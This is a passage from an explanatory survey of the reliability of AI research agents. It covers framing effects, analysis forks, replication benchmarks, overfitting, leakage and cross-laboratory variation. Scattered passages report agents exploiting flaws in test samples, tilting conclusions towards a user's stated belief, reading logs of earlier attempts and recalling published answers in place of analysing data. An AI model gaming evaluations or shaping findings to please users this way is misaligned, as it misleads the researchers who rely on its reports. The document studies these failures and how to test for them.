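| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These samples were flawed because Liu had built them by reusing a limited pool of random shocks, and some of Terra's models exploited the repetition. Even if every such run counts against the finding, Terra's gap between optimistic and sceptical instructions is still 42 points.

The optimistic sentence produced more positive conclusions even in samples with no signal. This counts against the agents' response to it, though that response could be defended on the grounds that someone who hears that earlier research found a signal should need less new evidence to believe in it. Readers of the report who already know the earlier research would also count it twice, once in their own judgement and again, without realising it, in the agent's.

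The agents' conclusions also varied when the instructions stayed the same. In a separate set of simulations without the flaw, Liu ran each of 40 samples three times under neutral instructions. Two runs on the same sample reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Changing the sentence had a larger effect than repeating the run. Opus's positive conclusions rose by 29 percentage points from the sceptical version to the optimistic one, so at least 29% of its verdicts must have changed.

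### Choices that a fixed list misses

To find out which choices drive the disagreement, a researcher needs a list of the choices the agents made. Researchers usually draw up the list first and then sort each analysis into it. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead describes a system that reads the code of finished analyses, extracts each decision, and groups the decisions into forks without a predefined list. People check the doubtful groupings.

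They applied it to 204 of the football analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by the original human teams. The 223 analyses contained 317 forks with 777 options in total. Most forks were rare, and only 17 were both common and truly contested. The list that Bertran and colleagues had used lacked 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often, including several that more than half of the analyses reached.

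The method for estimating standard errors influenced the verdict most. Other influential forks included how to handle players with no skin-tone rating and how to treat the middle skin-tone category. A user could easily describe the hypothesis carefully without mentioning any of these. The influence scores are only a guide, because agents chose their own combinations of options and some options tend to occur together. All the forks combined predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts among analyses that Balaji and colleagues had held out.

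Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions from the agents' reports and 53% from the human ones, so reading the reports would not have produced the same list. The list also varies a little. When they repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317, though the common forks appeared reliably.

### When the instructions leave things out

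An agent has to decide for itself whatever its instructions leave out. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) increased how much was left out step by step. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four published machine-learning papers and their code. They deleted between one and five functions, averaging about 26 lines each, and gave the agent the remaining code and the paper without its numerical results. The agent had to rewrite the missing functions, run the experiments and get every result within 5% of the original.

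Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the test, succeeded on 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. If the two functions were independent and equally difficult, its expected success rate with two missing would be about 13% (0.365 squared). With five missing, most models scored close to zero. These models are long out of date and current ones would surely score higher, but the results show how quickly a few missing functions can lower the success rate.

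The paper's text barely helped GPT-4o when one function was missing, because the agent could often infer what was missing from the surrounding code. It passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. With four functions missing and no paper, it failed every task. A written description therefore matters most when the agent has little other information, as is normal in new research.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers without the original code. Human checkers had already reproduced these results with that code. The agents received the original data, a description of the methods extracted from each paper, and empty results tables to fill in. Between 78% and 91% of the coefficients they produced had the same sign as the published ones, depending on the model and scaffold. Guessing "positive"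 every time would have matched 68% of the published signs.

The largest source of errors was the papers, which often described the analysis too vaguely to reproduce. One paper omitted the codes its data used for party membership. Democrats had the code 200, but Claude Code assumed 100 and got results that were 20% to 40% off. OpenCode, a different scaffold running GPT-5.4, guessed correctly and came closer. Another paper did not specify which of several F-statistics it reported. An agent can guess missing details correctly, so a successful reproduction doesn't prove that the description was complete.

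Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. For more than 80% of tables, the accuracy grade changed by no more than one step on their scale. But about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs, judged by the original papers' standard errors. A user who needs only the direction of an effect can therefore trust a single run more than a user who needs the exact figure for a later calculation.

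Complete instructions can narrow the spread of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's original figure. The agents still had to make some choices the team had not written down, but these didn't change the conclusion.

### How to test for it

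The tester first paraphrases the task in several ways and asks a colleague to confirm that the versions mean the same thing. Keeping the meaning the same is hard, because even changing "older patients" to "patients over 65" makes a choice that the original left to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording hurt general-purpose agents more than broken tools did, so this step is worth doing even if the user has no opinion to reveal.

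The tester then varies only the user's stated expectation. One version of the request describes the hypothesis as likely, one describes it as unlikely, and one gives no expectation. If the agent's conclusion shifts to match the expectation, its report partly reflects the user's opinion.

The next step is to repeat all of this on data without the effect being tested. In the patient records, the tester can shuffle the ages, so that each patient keeps their treatment and blood pressure but gets someone else's age. The drug may still work, but any sign that it works better in older patients is now due to chance. If the records come from several hospitals, shuffling within each one is safer, because shuffling across them also erases real differences between hospitals. Each run should have a fresh shuffle, since a single one might contain a chance pattern that affects every run.

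If an agent raises false alarms at an intended rate of 5%, a tester should expect one in 20 shuffled runs, and would see four or more only 1.6% of the time. But the four agents, given neutral instructions, predicted success in 16% to 44% of cases across 110 of Liu's simulated samples with no signal. A conventional statistical test, adjusted for trying several predictors, raised a false alarm in 8% of the same samples. When Miao and colleagues tested agents on shuffled data, the agents still reported effects that leaned towards their assigned beliefs.

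An agent could pass this test by never finding anything, so the tester also needs data with a known effect. In Liu's results, Qwen3-32B, a small open model, predicted success in 44% of samples with the strongest signal and 40% of comparable samples with none, so the 44% is little evidence of skill. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two lightweight checks for the same purpose. Both involve making reasonable changes to the data or analysis and seeing whether the agent can still tell signal from noise.

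A test like this with four wordings, three expectations, real and shuffled data, and five runs of each combination would take 120 runs. An analysis by one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 120 runs at that price would cost about $200. Each expectation would get 20 runs on the real data. If 14 of 20 optimistic runs and 6 of 20 sceptical runs found an effect, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). A split of 12 to 8 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34), and the tester would need more runs to detect a difference that small.

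Finally, the tester publishes every result and the exact instructions. The standard format is a specification curve, which plots all the estimates from lowest to highest with their margins of error. A grid underneath marks the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see whether, say, all the positive results come from analyses that ignored shared doctors.

Miao and colleagues condense the curve into an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value is a warning that the reported result may be atypical. In the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. But an m-value depends on which analyses the agents try, and Gao and Xiao's agents tried a narrower range than human teams had, so a claim that looks typical among one model's runs may be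 less typical among all the analyses an expert would accept.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The traditional remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data, so they can't adjust the plan to suit the result. This protection is much weaker if the data already exist and an agent can analyse them in minutes. As *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out, a researcher with a released model can run the analysis, look at the result and revise the analysis as often as they like. A plan written afterwards looks the same as one written before. In the patient-records example, withholding the blood-pressure readings until the agent has submitted its plan could restore some of the protection.

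The agent must also follow the plan. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 39 published claims that human teams had already retested on new data. In those retests, 20 of the claims held up. The agent reads the original paper, looks for suitable new data, writes a preregistration, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim holds.

GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5-mini on 19, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis, so running the code successfully did not guarantee the right conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues list departures from the registered plan among the causes of wrong decisions. When they withheld the original code, GPT-5 wrote better plans but agreed with the human teams less often, because it had to write all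 the code itself.

A user can also specify only the standard of evidence. Liu added one sentence telling the agents to predict success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried. In samples with no signal, the false alarm rate then fell from 34% to 3% for Opus, from 41% to 1% for Terra, and from 20% to zero for Sol.

The stricter standard also led the agents to miss more discoveries. With the strongest signal, Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, Sol's from 59% to 6% and Terra's from 71% to 15%. Some loss is unavoidable with a stricter standard, but a conventional test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have detected the signal about 25% of the time, so Sol and Terra became more cautious than the instruction required. Liu suggests letting the agent search for effects, then using a fixed test on data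 it has never seen to decide whether they are real.

A fixed plan makes a result repeatable without making it robust, because it tests only one way of analyzing the data. If the scientist registers a plan that splits patients at age 65, every run may find the same age effect, and nobody will learn that the effect disappears when age is treated as a continuous variable.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announced a second benchmark for this problem. The non-profit, which also worked on ReplicatorBench, wants to test whether agents choose among reasonable analyses consistently, transparently and with justification. It had no results to report in June, when it described the project. Consistency will need careful scoring, because an agent that always makes the same arbitrary choice is also consistent.

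Gao and Xiao offer a way to specify many analyses at once. One agent lists the points in a published study where the analysis could have been done differently. A second agent rejects the invalid options and chooses the appropriate error estimate before anyone has seen a result. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. They applied this method to ten studies from a leading management journal, for tens of dollars each.

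The effect usually kept its published direction but often lost its statistical significance. In one study, 95% of the valid specifications agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. Significance depended on how the error was estimated. The published analysis had grouped its observations too finely, as an analysis of the patient records would if it ignored which patients shared a doctor. Preregistering that analysis would have prevented later tampering but would not have corrected the mistake.

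## How results change with new data

An agent working on the patient records might write a formula that predicts which patients the drug will help. The formula is right for 85% of the patients the scientist set aside for testing, but for only 70% of patients at a second hospital. A plan registered in advance would not show why accuracy fell, because at least three different faults can cause such a drop.

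One reason results can change with new data is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a method and the data it is applied to. If a method is developed at one hospital and applied at another, the second hospital may see sicker patients, or its nurses may let people rest before taking their blood pressure.

Another explanation is adaptive overfitting. If the agent tried several hundred formulas on the same set-aside patients and kept the best, part of the 85% comes from a chance fit to those patients.

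The third is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the agent or its model before the test. The agent may have downloaded a public file that includes the same patients. The base model's training data may also have included the published study, a problem researchers usually call contamination.

Fresh patients from the first hospital help to separate these faults.

| Fault | Fresh patients, first hospital | Second hospital | Other signs |
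|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 85% | 70% | The fall differs from one hospital to the next |
| Adaptive overfitting | 70% | 70% | The test score crept up over many attempts |
| Leakage | 70% | 70% | The score was high at the first attempt, or stays high when the agent has no data |

### Drug molecules: all three faults in one study

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve software that predicts 36 properties of molecules, such as how long a drug stays in the body. An agent could change the description of the molecules, the model or the training data, but only one of these per attempt. When the search ended, the team froze the best version for each kind of change and scored it once on test molecules whose answers no agent had seen.

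On a set of 22 molecular properties, the best of 100 changes to the model beat a strong existing method by 4.1% on the validation data, which the agents could query, but by only 0.3% on the test data. Ning and colleagues attribute this gap to picking the luckiest of many attempts. But the gap was already present in the first saved version, so the validation and test molecules may also have differed.

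On a smaller collection of four properties, extra data the agents found raised the validation score by 2.2% but lowered the test score by 1.9%. This looks like distribution shift, because the new measurements came from different laboratory assays.

The agents also proposed three public datasets that contained 64% to 89% of the test molecules for the property being predicted. A filter outside the agents' control rejected any file that contained more than 5% of the test molecules and removed exact and near copies of them from the rest. Eighteen sources passed, and one improved predictions about the liver enzyme CYP2C9 by 17%. The data that did harm had also passed this filter, which can detect copies but not mismatches between assays.

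Leakage was a problem long before research agents. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found that leakage had affected 294 published papers across 17 of them. Many of the errors were human mistakes, such as preparing the training and test data together. Leakage is still a problem, and agents create new ways for it to happen because they look for data and open files on their own. In early runs of the benchmark described in ARIA's *an ai scientist benchmark* (2026), some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. ARIA, the British research funder, now isolates each run. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published conclusion of the football study and never analysed the data.

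### Why repeated queries wear out a test set

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when each question put to a dataset depends on the answers to earlier ones. In an extreme case, a test set contains 1,000 patients whose outcomes are coin tosses. If an agent submits 500 files of random guesses and sees each file's score, the best file will score about 55%, even though no formula can beat 50% on new patients.

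The agent can get a much higher test score by combining the files. It reverses every guess in the files that scored below 50%, then takes the majority vote of all 500 files for each patient. Each file now agrees with the test answers about 51.3% of the time, and these small advantages add up. The combined prediction scores about 71% on the test set but still 50% on other patients. A standard correction for 500 attempts would not cover the combined prediction, because it assumes that nobody used the test answers to design the attempts.

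Few agents would do this deliberately, but an agent that keeps every change that raised its score is slowly doing something similar. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out how far the score can drift. If the agent's model can depend on the test set only through one of M possible histories of feedback, then with probability 1 − δ the measured error rate on n test cases lies within this distance of the true one:

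√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

More feedback allows more possible histories, which widens the margin. Telling the agent only whether a new model beat the previous best keeps the number of possible histories, M, small. With 5,000 test cases, 50 submissions and a limit of seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

In practice, overfitting is often much milder than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu let Claude Opus agents query validation scores up to several hundred times on eight machine-learning datasets, and the scores stayed close to those on hidden data. Replacing the numerical score with a yes or no didn't make the agents' models worse. Serious overfitting appeared when the team gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In that setup, the validation score was more than 10% better than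 the score on hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

To detect this overfitting, the team condensed each method into 128 tokens and asked a fresh agent to rebuild it using only that summary and the training data. Real improvements usually survived the rebuild, but those that relied on the validation answers did not. The check caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

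*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the individual changes an agent keeps are real improvements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the agent chose which to accept using the same 2,000 test cases. When it always chose the best-scoring change, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 unused cases. Yet the test set overstated the total gain of about 7 percentage points by only 0.4 points. A reused test set may therefore measure overall progress fairly well without reliably showing which changes caused it, which matters if the agent's report presents each change as a discovery.

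Sun and colleagues' own method reports only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no false improvements and ended with almost the same total gain.

The damage isn't always small. Codex's forest-carbon model, described earlier, ended up worse than the original on the test data.

### Building the test

The tester should hold out whole hospitals instead of random patients. Patients at one hospital share doctors, equipment and record-keeping habits, so a random split puts the same quirks in both the training and test data, and the agent gets credit for learning them. Even with ten thousand patients, data from four hospitals includes only four examples of how hospitals differ. Laboratory samples processed in the same machine run should also be held out together, as should records from the same period if the method will be used on later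 records.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built many of the 118 problems in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* this way. In one, the agent studies how 11 crystals bend light and proposes a general formula, which the team tests on three other materials. The team uses some measurements of each new material to set the formula's constants and the rest to score the formula. This is fair because a scientist using the formula on a new crystal would also have to measure its constants.

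The agent may query a validation set during its work, but it should get only one score from the final set. The answers should be stored on a machine it can't reach. If the team revises the agent after seeing a poor final score, the next version needs a new final set, because the team can also overfit to the old one.

Testing models on data newer than their training data helps prevent them from answering from memory. For *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took scientific relations from papers whose journal and preprint dates both fell after the models' knowledge cutoffs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes tests built on research that was not yet public, so agents couldn't find the answers online either. An older precaution is to publish only part of a benchmark. FutureHouse withheld 20% of the questions in *LAB-Bench*, its 2024 biology benchmark, to monitor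 contamination.

New data can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Testing several models with different training cutoffs helps separate these causes, because if each model's scores start to fall at its own cutoff, a change in the world is unlikely to be the reason.

Testers can also check for memorized answers by asking a model for the answer without supplying the data. Huang and colleagues gave fourteen models only the names and descriptions of the variables and asked for the published formula. All fourteen produced the correct formula for 11 of the 118 problems, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, at 44%. A tester can also reverse a well-known hypothesis so that repeating the familiar conclusion gives the wrong answer, as Bertran and colleagues did with the programming trial.

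### Comparing the old score with the new one

A common summary divides the accuracy on shifted data by the original accuracy. This can make very different agents look alike.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 72% | 32% |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Percentage points lost | 18 | 8 |
| Error rate | 10% to 28% | 60% to 68% |

Agent A now makes nearly three times as many errors. Agent B was already wrong more often than not and is now slightly worse. If each question has four possible answers, guessing would score 25%, so agent A has kept 72% of its advantage over guessing (47 of 65 points) and agent B has kept 47% (7 of 15).

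The ratio also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. With 50 independent cases in each condition, A's loss is 18 ± 15 points and B's is 8 ± 19, so B may not have lost anything. The report should give both accuracies and the number of cases.

An average over hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. An agent that scores 85% at nine hospitals and 35% at the tenth has a mean score of 80%. An average also hid differences among the ten properties in one of Ning and colleagues' collections. The mean improvement on test data was 1.1%, but the error fell by 15% for one property and rose by 5% for another.

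The tester should report the worst group's score and size alongside the mean score. When groups are small, the lowest score is partly due to chance. If an agent's true accuracy is 80% at all ten hospitals and each supplies 20 cases, the lowest score will average about 66%. Testing the agent on new cases from the lowest-scoring hospital can show whether its accuracy is really lower there.

### SlowLab: unfamiliar greenhouses and weather

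*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tested agents at simulated greenhouse sites that the agents had never seen. Each site has its own plant variety, building and prices. The agent has four compartments for one year and chooses six settings for each crop, including temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of lamplight. A crop takes 180 days, so the agent has time for about two rounds. After planting, it can't change a crop's settings and can only destroy the crop.

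At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings. A hidden program calculates the profit per square metre those settings would earn in three other years of weather, with two planting dates in each year.

Ding and Feng fixed the models, prompts, sample size and statistical tests in advance. They ran three inexpensive models twice on each of 48 sites and averaged the repeats so each site counted once. They compared the models with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that estimates how the result depends on the settings and then tries the settings with the largest expected improvement.

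| Method | Profit before any experiments (€/m²) | Profit after one year (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Standard grower's settings | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the agents' recommendations were about as good as settings a grower could have used from the start. They did worse than the optimiser by €4.0 to €5.6, and all three 95% intervals were entirely above €2, which Ding and Feng had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that matters.

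The agents could read sensors while the crops grew, but in at least 94% of these campaigns they waited for the first round to finish before planting again, so the readings couldn't influence what they planted. Access to the readings didn't help the optimiser either. When Ding and Feng gave the agents' final evidence to the optimiser's selection step, profit rose by at most €1.67 on average, so most of the gap came from where the agents started and what they tried.

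The comparison favoured the optimiser. Ding and Feng had tuned it on other sites and started it from the standard grower's settings, whereas the agents had to begin with their own guesses. Ding and Feng had replaced a simpler optimiser because, in the pilot, it did worse than using the standard settings with no experiments. They also found a programming error after the first part of the study. Correcting it raised the optimiser's score from 31.10 to 33.62 and widened GLM's deficit from €1.43, which was not statistically significant, to €3.99. They publish both sets of results.

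The 48 sites were new to the agents but came from the same distribution as the sites used for tuning, so SlowLab's main result measures performance at unfamiliar sites, not the loss after a shift in distribution. In a side check on 16 sites, Ding and Feng set the heat exchange through the side walls to 4 units, outside the usual range of 1 to 3. DeepSeek's deficit shrank from €5.23 to €2.19 and GLM's from €4.31 to €0.90, while MiMo went from €3.04 behind to €0.30 ahead.

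Changing one building parameter altered the ranking. A real greenhouse could differ from the simulation by more than that, since the simulator failed its own check against measured temperature and humidity.

### LabBench: private laboratory records

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on data they are unlikely to have seen. Its 20 tasks come from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and must interpret them or choose what to do next. Each task has 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

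GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, with 95% intervals of roughly 34% to 49%. Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18% and 30%. The agents passed 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was and 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

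Each agent attempted each task only once, so repeatability is unknown. The authors work for Gamow Labs, the company that built the benchmark, and they use the article to invite customers to commission more such tasks. They also reworked any task that a test agent passed too easily, which lowers the scores by design. A laboratory's actual decision is also not always the best one available.

Reilly and colleagues checked whether the tasks were impossible. For each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong, they added one sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. It then got all five right, again in one run each. That is unlikely to be luck, but some of the hints were strong. One was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, which comes close to giving the answer.

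### Deliberately changing the laws

LabBench has no matching set of familiar tasks, so it can't show how much worse an agent does on unfamiliar ones. There is little evidence on how research agents perform under a deliberate shift. Ning and colleagues' collections and SlowLab's wall experiment each provide some, but only in one field and with few shifted cases.

For a more direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues took 20 classical scientific relations and 24 from recent papers and made an altered version of each, for example by changing an exponent. The agent had to work out the formula, and strict success required accurate predictions on new inputs and the exact expression.

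Given four measurements, nine models averaged 58.6% on the original classical laws and zero on the altered ones. On the recent relations, the average fell from 21.3% to 8.9%. The larger drop on classical laws suggests that the models relied on remembered laws even when the measurements did not fit them.

With only four measurements, though, several altered formulas might fit the data, whereas someone who knows the usual law needs little data to confirm it. Part of the fall could therefore reflect the loss of useful background knowledge rather than a failure to follow the evidence. When the models could choose their own experiments, the best of them still found only 1.7% of the altered classical laws and 16.7% of the altered recent ones.

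## How results change in another laboratory

Four American laboratories tested the same rhodium catalyst under an agreed protocol and measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and methane. The catalyst turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step towards making fuel, and methane is an unwanted by-product. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory led the study, published in *Nature Catalysis* in July 2026. According to Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science*, the teams traced the disagreement to a handful of causes, and one of the biggest was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the teams standardised their methods further.

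Researchers call this kind of exercise a round robin. Robert Rioux, a co-author quoted in Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026), describes this one as the first in heterogeneous catalysis (the use of solid catalysts on gases or liquids) to quantify the uncertainty between laboratories.

An agent that learns from one laboratory's data can't learn the effect of anything the laboratory never changes. Suppose a laboratory always stirs a reaction gently, and an agent finds that heating the flask above 80 °C brings no further gain. Above that temperature, the ingredients mix too slowly to keep up with the reaction. In a laboratory that stirs harder, more heat would still help, so the agent's advice to stop at 80 °C would be wrong there.

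Pooling data from several laboratories doesn't solve this on its own. If one laboratory tested mostly rhodium catalysts and another mostly nickel ones, the agent could mistake a difference between the laboratories for a difference between the metals. The agent needs data that identify the laboratory each result came from and include some catalysts that every laboratory has tested.

A robot may also dispense a different volume from the one in its instructions, as King pointed out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that do physical experiments, gives a made-up example of how this can mislead an agent. A robot told to dispense 200 microlitres delivers 200 half the time and 188 the other half, and the reaction works only at 200. An agent that sees only the commands learns that the recipe works 50% of the time. This is correct for that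 robot, but the recipe would always work on a robot that always delivers 200 and never on one that always delivers 188. Weighing each dose would let the agent tell whether a failure came from the chemistry or the pipetting.

Xu and colleagues also cite real experiments in which ordinary air-displacement pipettes became inaccurate with liquids more than about 100 times as viscous as water. The experimenters kept the error within 5%, even at more than about 1,000 times the viscosity of water, by adjusting how fast the pipettes drew up and released the liquid. But those settings apply only to the pipettes and liquids tested.

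### Variation within and between laboratories

Suppose that repeated runs of a reaction in one laboratory give yields with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the laboratories' own long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. If m laboratories each do n runs, the standard error of the overall average is

√( (3² + 1²/n) / m )

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
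| 1 run in one laboratory | 3.2 |
| 100 runs in one laboratory | 3.0 |
| 1 run in each of four laboratories | 1.6 |
| 25 runs in each of four laboratories | 1.5 |

Four runs in four laboratories give a better estimate of how an agent performs across laboratories than a hundred runs in one. The hundred runs can also mislead, because their spread reflects only the variation within that laboratory. A tester who calculated a 95% margin from them would get ±0.2 points, which is right for that laboratory, but the margin for laboratories in general is about ±6 points.

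Four laboratories are too few to measure the variation between laboratories precisely. With only four, an estimated standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.7 to 11 points.

Few fields know how large this variation normally is. In a webinar, the bioenergy research consortium ChemCatBio notes that interlaboratory studies are the standard way to measure it, but that catalysis has had relatively few. The consortium also asks whether a reasonable variance for published catalyst rates could be as much as a factor of ten. Each kind of experiment probably needs its own study, because the causes of variation differ. In a round robin on splitting carbon dioxide with electricity, Hursán, Pellumbi and colleagues (*Toward Standardization in CO2 Electrolysis*, 2026) pointed to how laboratories measured temperature and heated the cell, and to pressure fluctuations.

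### What changes when an experiment moves

Xu and colleagues separate five kinds of transfer. The examples below apply them to a catalyst.

| Transfer to a new | Example | What the tester holds fixed or records |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Another batch of the catalyst | Holds the apparatus and measurement fixed |
| Apparatus | A different reactor | Uses matched samples and reference materials |
| Protocol | A different stirring speed | Records every changed step |
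| Scientific domain | A different reaction | States which relationship should still hold |
| Laboratory | Another site | Records local calibration and the operators' work |

Moving to another laboratory usually also changes the batch, the reactor and some details of the protocol. If the result then changes, the tester can't tell which of these differences caused it.

Exchanging samples helps two laboratories find out why their results differ. One laboratory makes a batch of catalyst and sends half to the other, and each also makes its own batch. If their results match for the shared batch but not for their own batches, the difference probably comes from how they make the catalyst. If their results differ for the shared batch too, the likely cause is the reactor or the measurement, although the catalyst could also have changed during shipping.

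Success with one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success with others. Ada, a self-driving laboratory, found recipes for making conductive palladium films by letting droplets dry on a surface. The researchers then transferred three of the recipes to spray coating. Xu and colleagues count this as a transfer between two coating methods on glass, and consider it an open question whether the recipes would work on flexible plastic.

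### Testing whether two laboratories agree

Suppose that one laboratory's average yield is 1.5 percentage points higher than another's, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1 to 4. Testing whether the laboratories agree requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone has agreed in advance to treat as unimportant. Xu and colleagues propose accepting a transfer only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

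With a margin of 5 points, the two laboratories are equivalent, because the interval from −1 to 4 lies between −5 and 5. With a margin of 3 points, the data don't establish equivalence, because the true difference could be as large as 4. The difference may still be 3 points or less.

Many reports give the result as "no significant difference", which means only that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A poor experiment can easily produce this result, because fewer runs give a wider interval.

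| Difference | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent at 5 points? | Equivalent at 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 to 4 | No | Yes | Not shown |
| 1.5 | −8 to 11 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 | Yes | No | No |

The laboratories in the second row might differ by 11 points, but a careless report could present them as agreeing. In the third row, careful measurement detected a real difference, but it is too small to matter.

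If the measured difference stayed at 1.5 points, the tester in the first row would need nearly three times as many runs to show equivalence at 3 points, because the interval would have to extend less than 1.5 points on either side instead of 2.5. Many statisticians use a 90% interval for this test, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. Here it would run from about −0.6 to 3.6, which is still too wide.

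The equivalence margin should depend on how someone will use the result. If a factory would switch catalysts for a gain of 4 points, a margin of 5 points is too wide. The tester also has to set the margin before seeing the data, because results from almost any two laboratories are equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

Showing that results are equivalent at two laboratories takes many runs when each run is scored only as a success or failure. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs at one laboratory and 16 of 20 at another, the difference is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from roughly −12 to 32 percentage points. If the true success rate were 90% at both, the tester would need about 190 runs at each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 10 percentage points. Measuring a yield or a concentration usually requires far fewer runs because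 each run provides more information.

### Failed trials

Robots drop vials, block needles and lose samples. Leaving out these failed trials can bias the results unless the failures are random, and in chemistry they often depend on what is in the vial. The review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists clogged dispensers, mixtures that separate and gels that set too early among the common failures.

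Suppose an agent tries 100 recipes. Half yield 80% and half yield 40%, so the average is 60%. The low-yield mixtures are stickier, so the robot finishes only 25 of those 50 trials, compared with 45 of the 50 high-yield ones. The average of the 70 finished trials is 66%. A second laboratory with a stronger pump finishes all 100 and gets 60%. The laboratories appear to differ by about 6 points, even though the chemistry is identical.

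Counting each failure as a yield of zero makes the error worse here, because it lowers the first laboratory's average to 46%. It also leads the agent to treat sticky mixtures as bad recipes when the problem is the pump, so the agent will keep avoiding them even in a laboratory that could handle them.

Xu and colleagues advise recording every attempt and labelling its outcome. A reaction that ran properly but made no product is a valid negative result, while a blocked needle is an execution failure and gives no yield measurement. If a yield is too low for the instrument to measure, the record should give it as a range, such as "below 2%". The report can then state how many trials the agent started and how many gave a valid result. It also helps to rerun by hand a random sample of the recipes that failed to run properly, to see whether their yields differ from the others'.

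### Instrument drift

An instrument's readings can change slowly as a lamp ages or a sensor gets dirty. Suppose a detector reads 0.1 points higher with each run, while an agent raises the temperature in small steps over 40 runs. The measured yield climbs by about 4 points even if temperature has no effect. The agent reports that heat improves the reaction, but a second laboratory with a new detector finds no effect.

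Human experimenters often guard against instrument drift by doing their runs in random order. An agent can't easily do this, because it chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. It tends to keep moving in whatever direction looks promising, so its settings change over time along with the instrument. The agent can check for drift by occasionally repeating a run at its starting temperature. If the yield rose by 4 points as the agent raised the temperature, but has also risen by 4 points at the starting temperature, the heat was not responsible.

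Xu and colleagues recommend measuring a stable reference material throughout the experiment and deciding in advance how much change is acceptable. If the reference passes at run 20 and fails at run 30, the laboratory stops, sets aside the results since run 20 and recalibrates. It then measures the reference again before continuing. The agent's confidence cannot replace these checks, because steady drift can look like a convincing trend.

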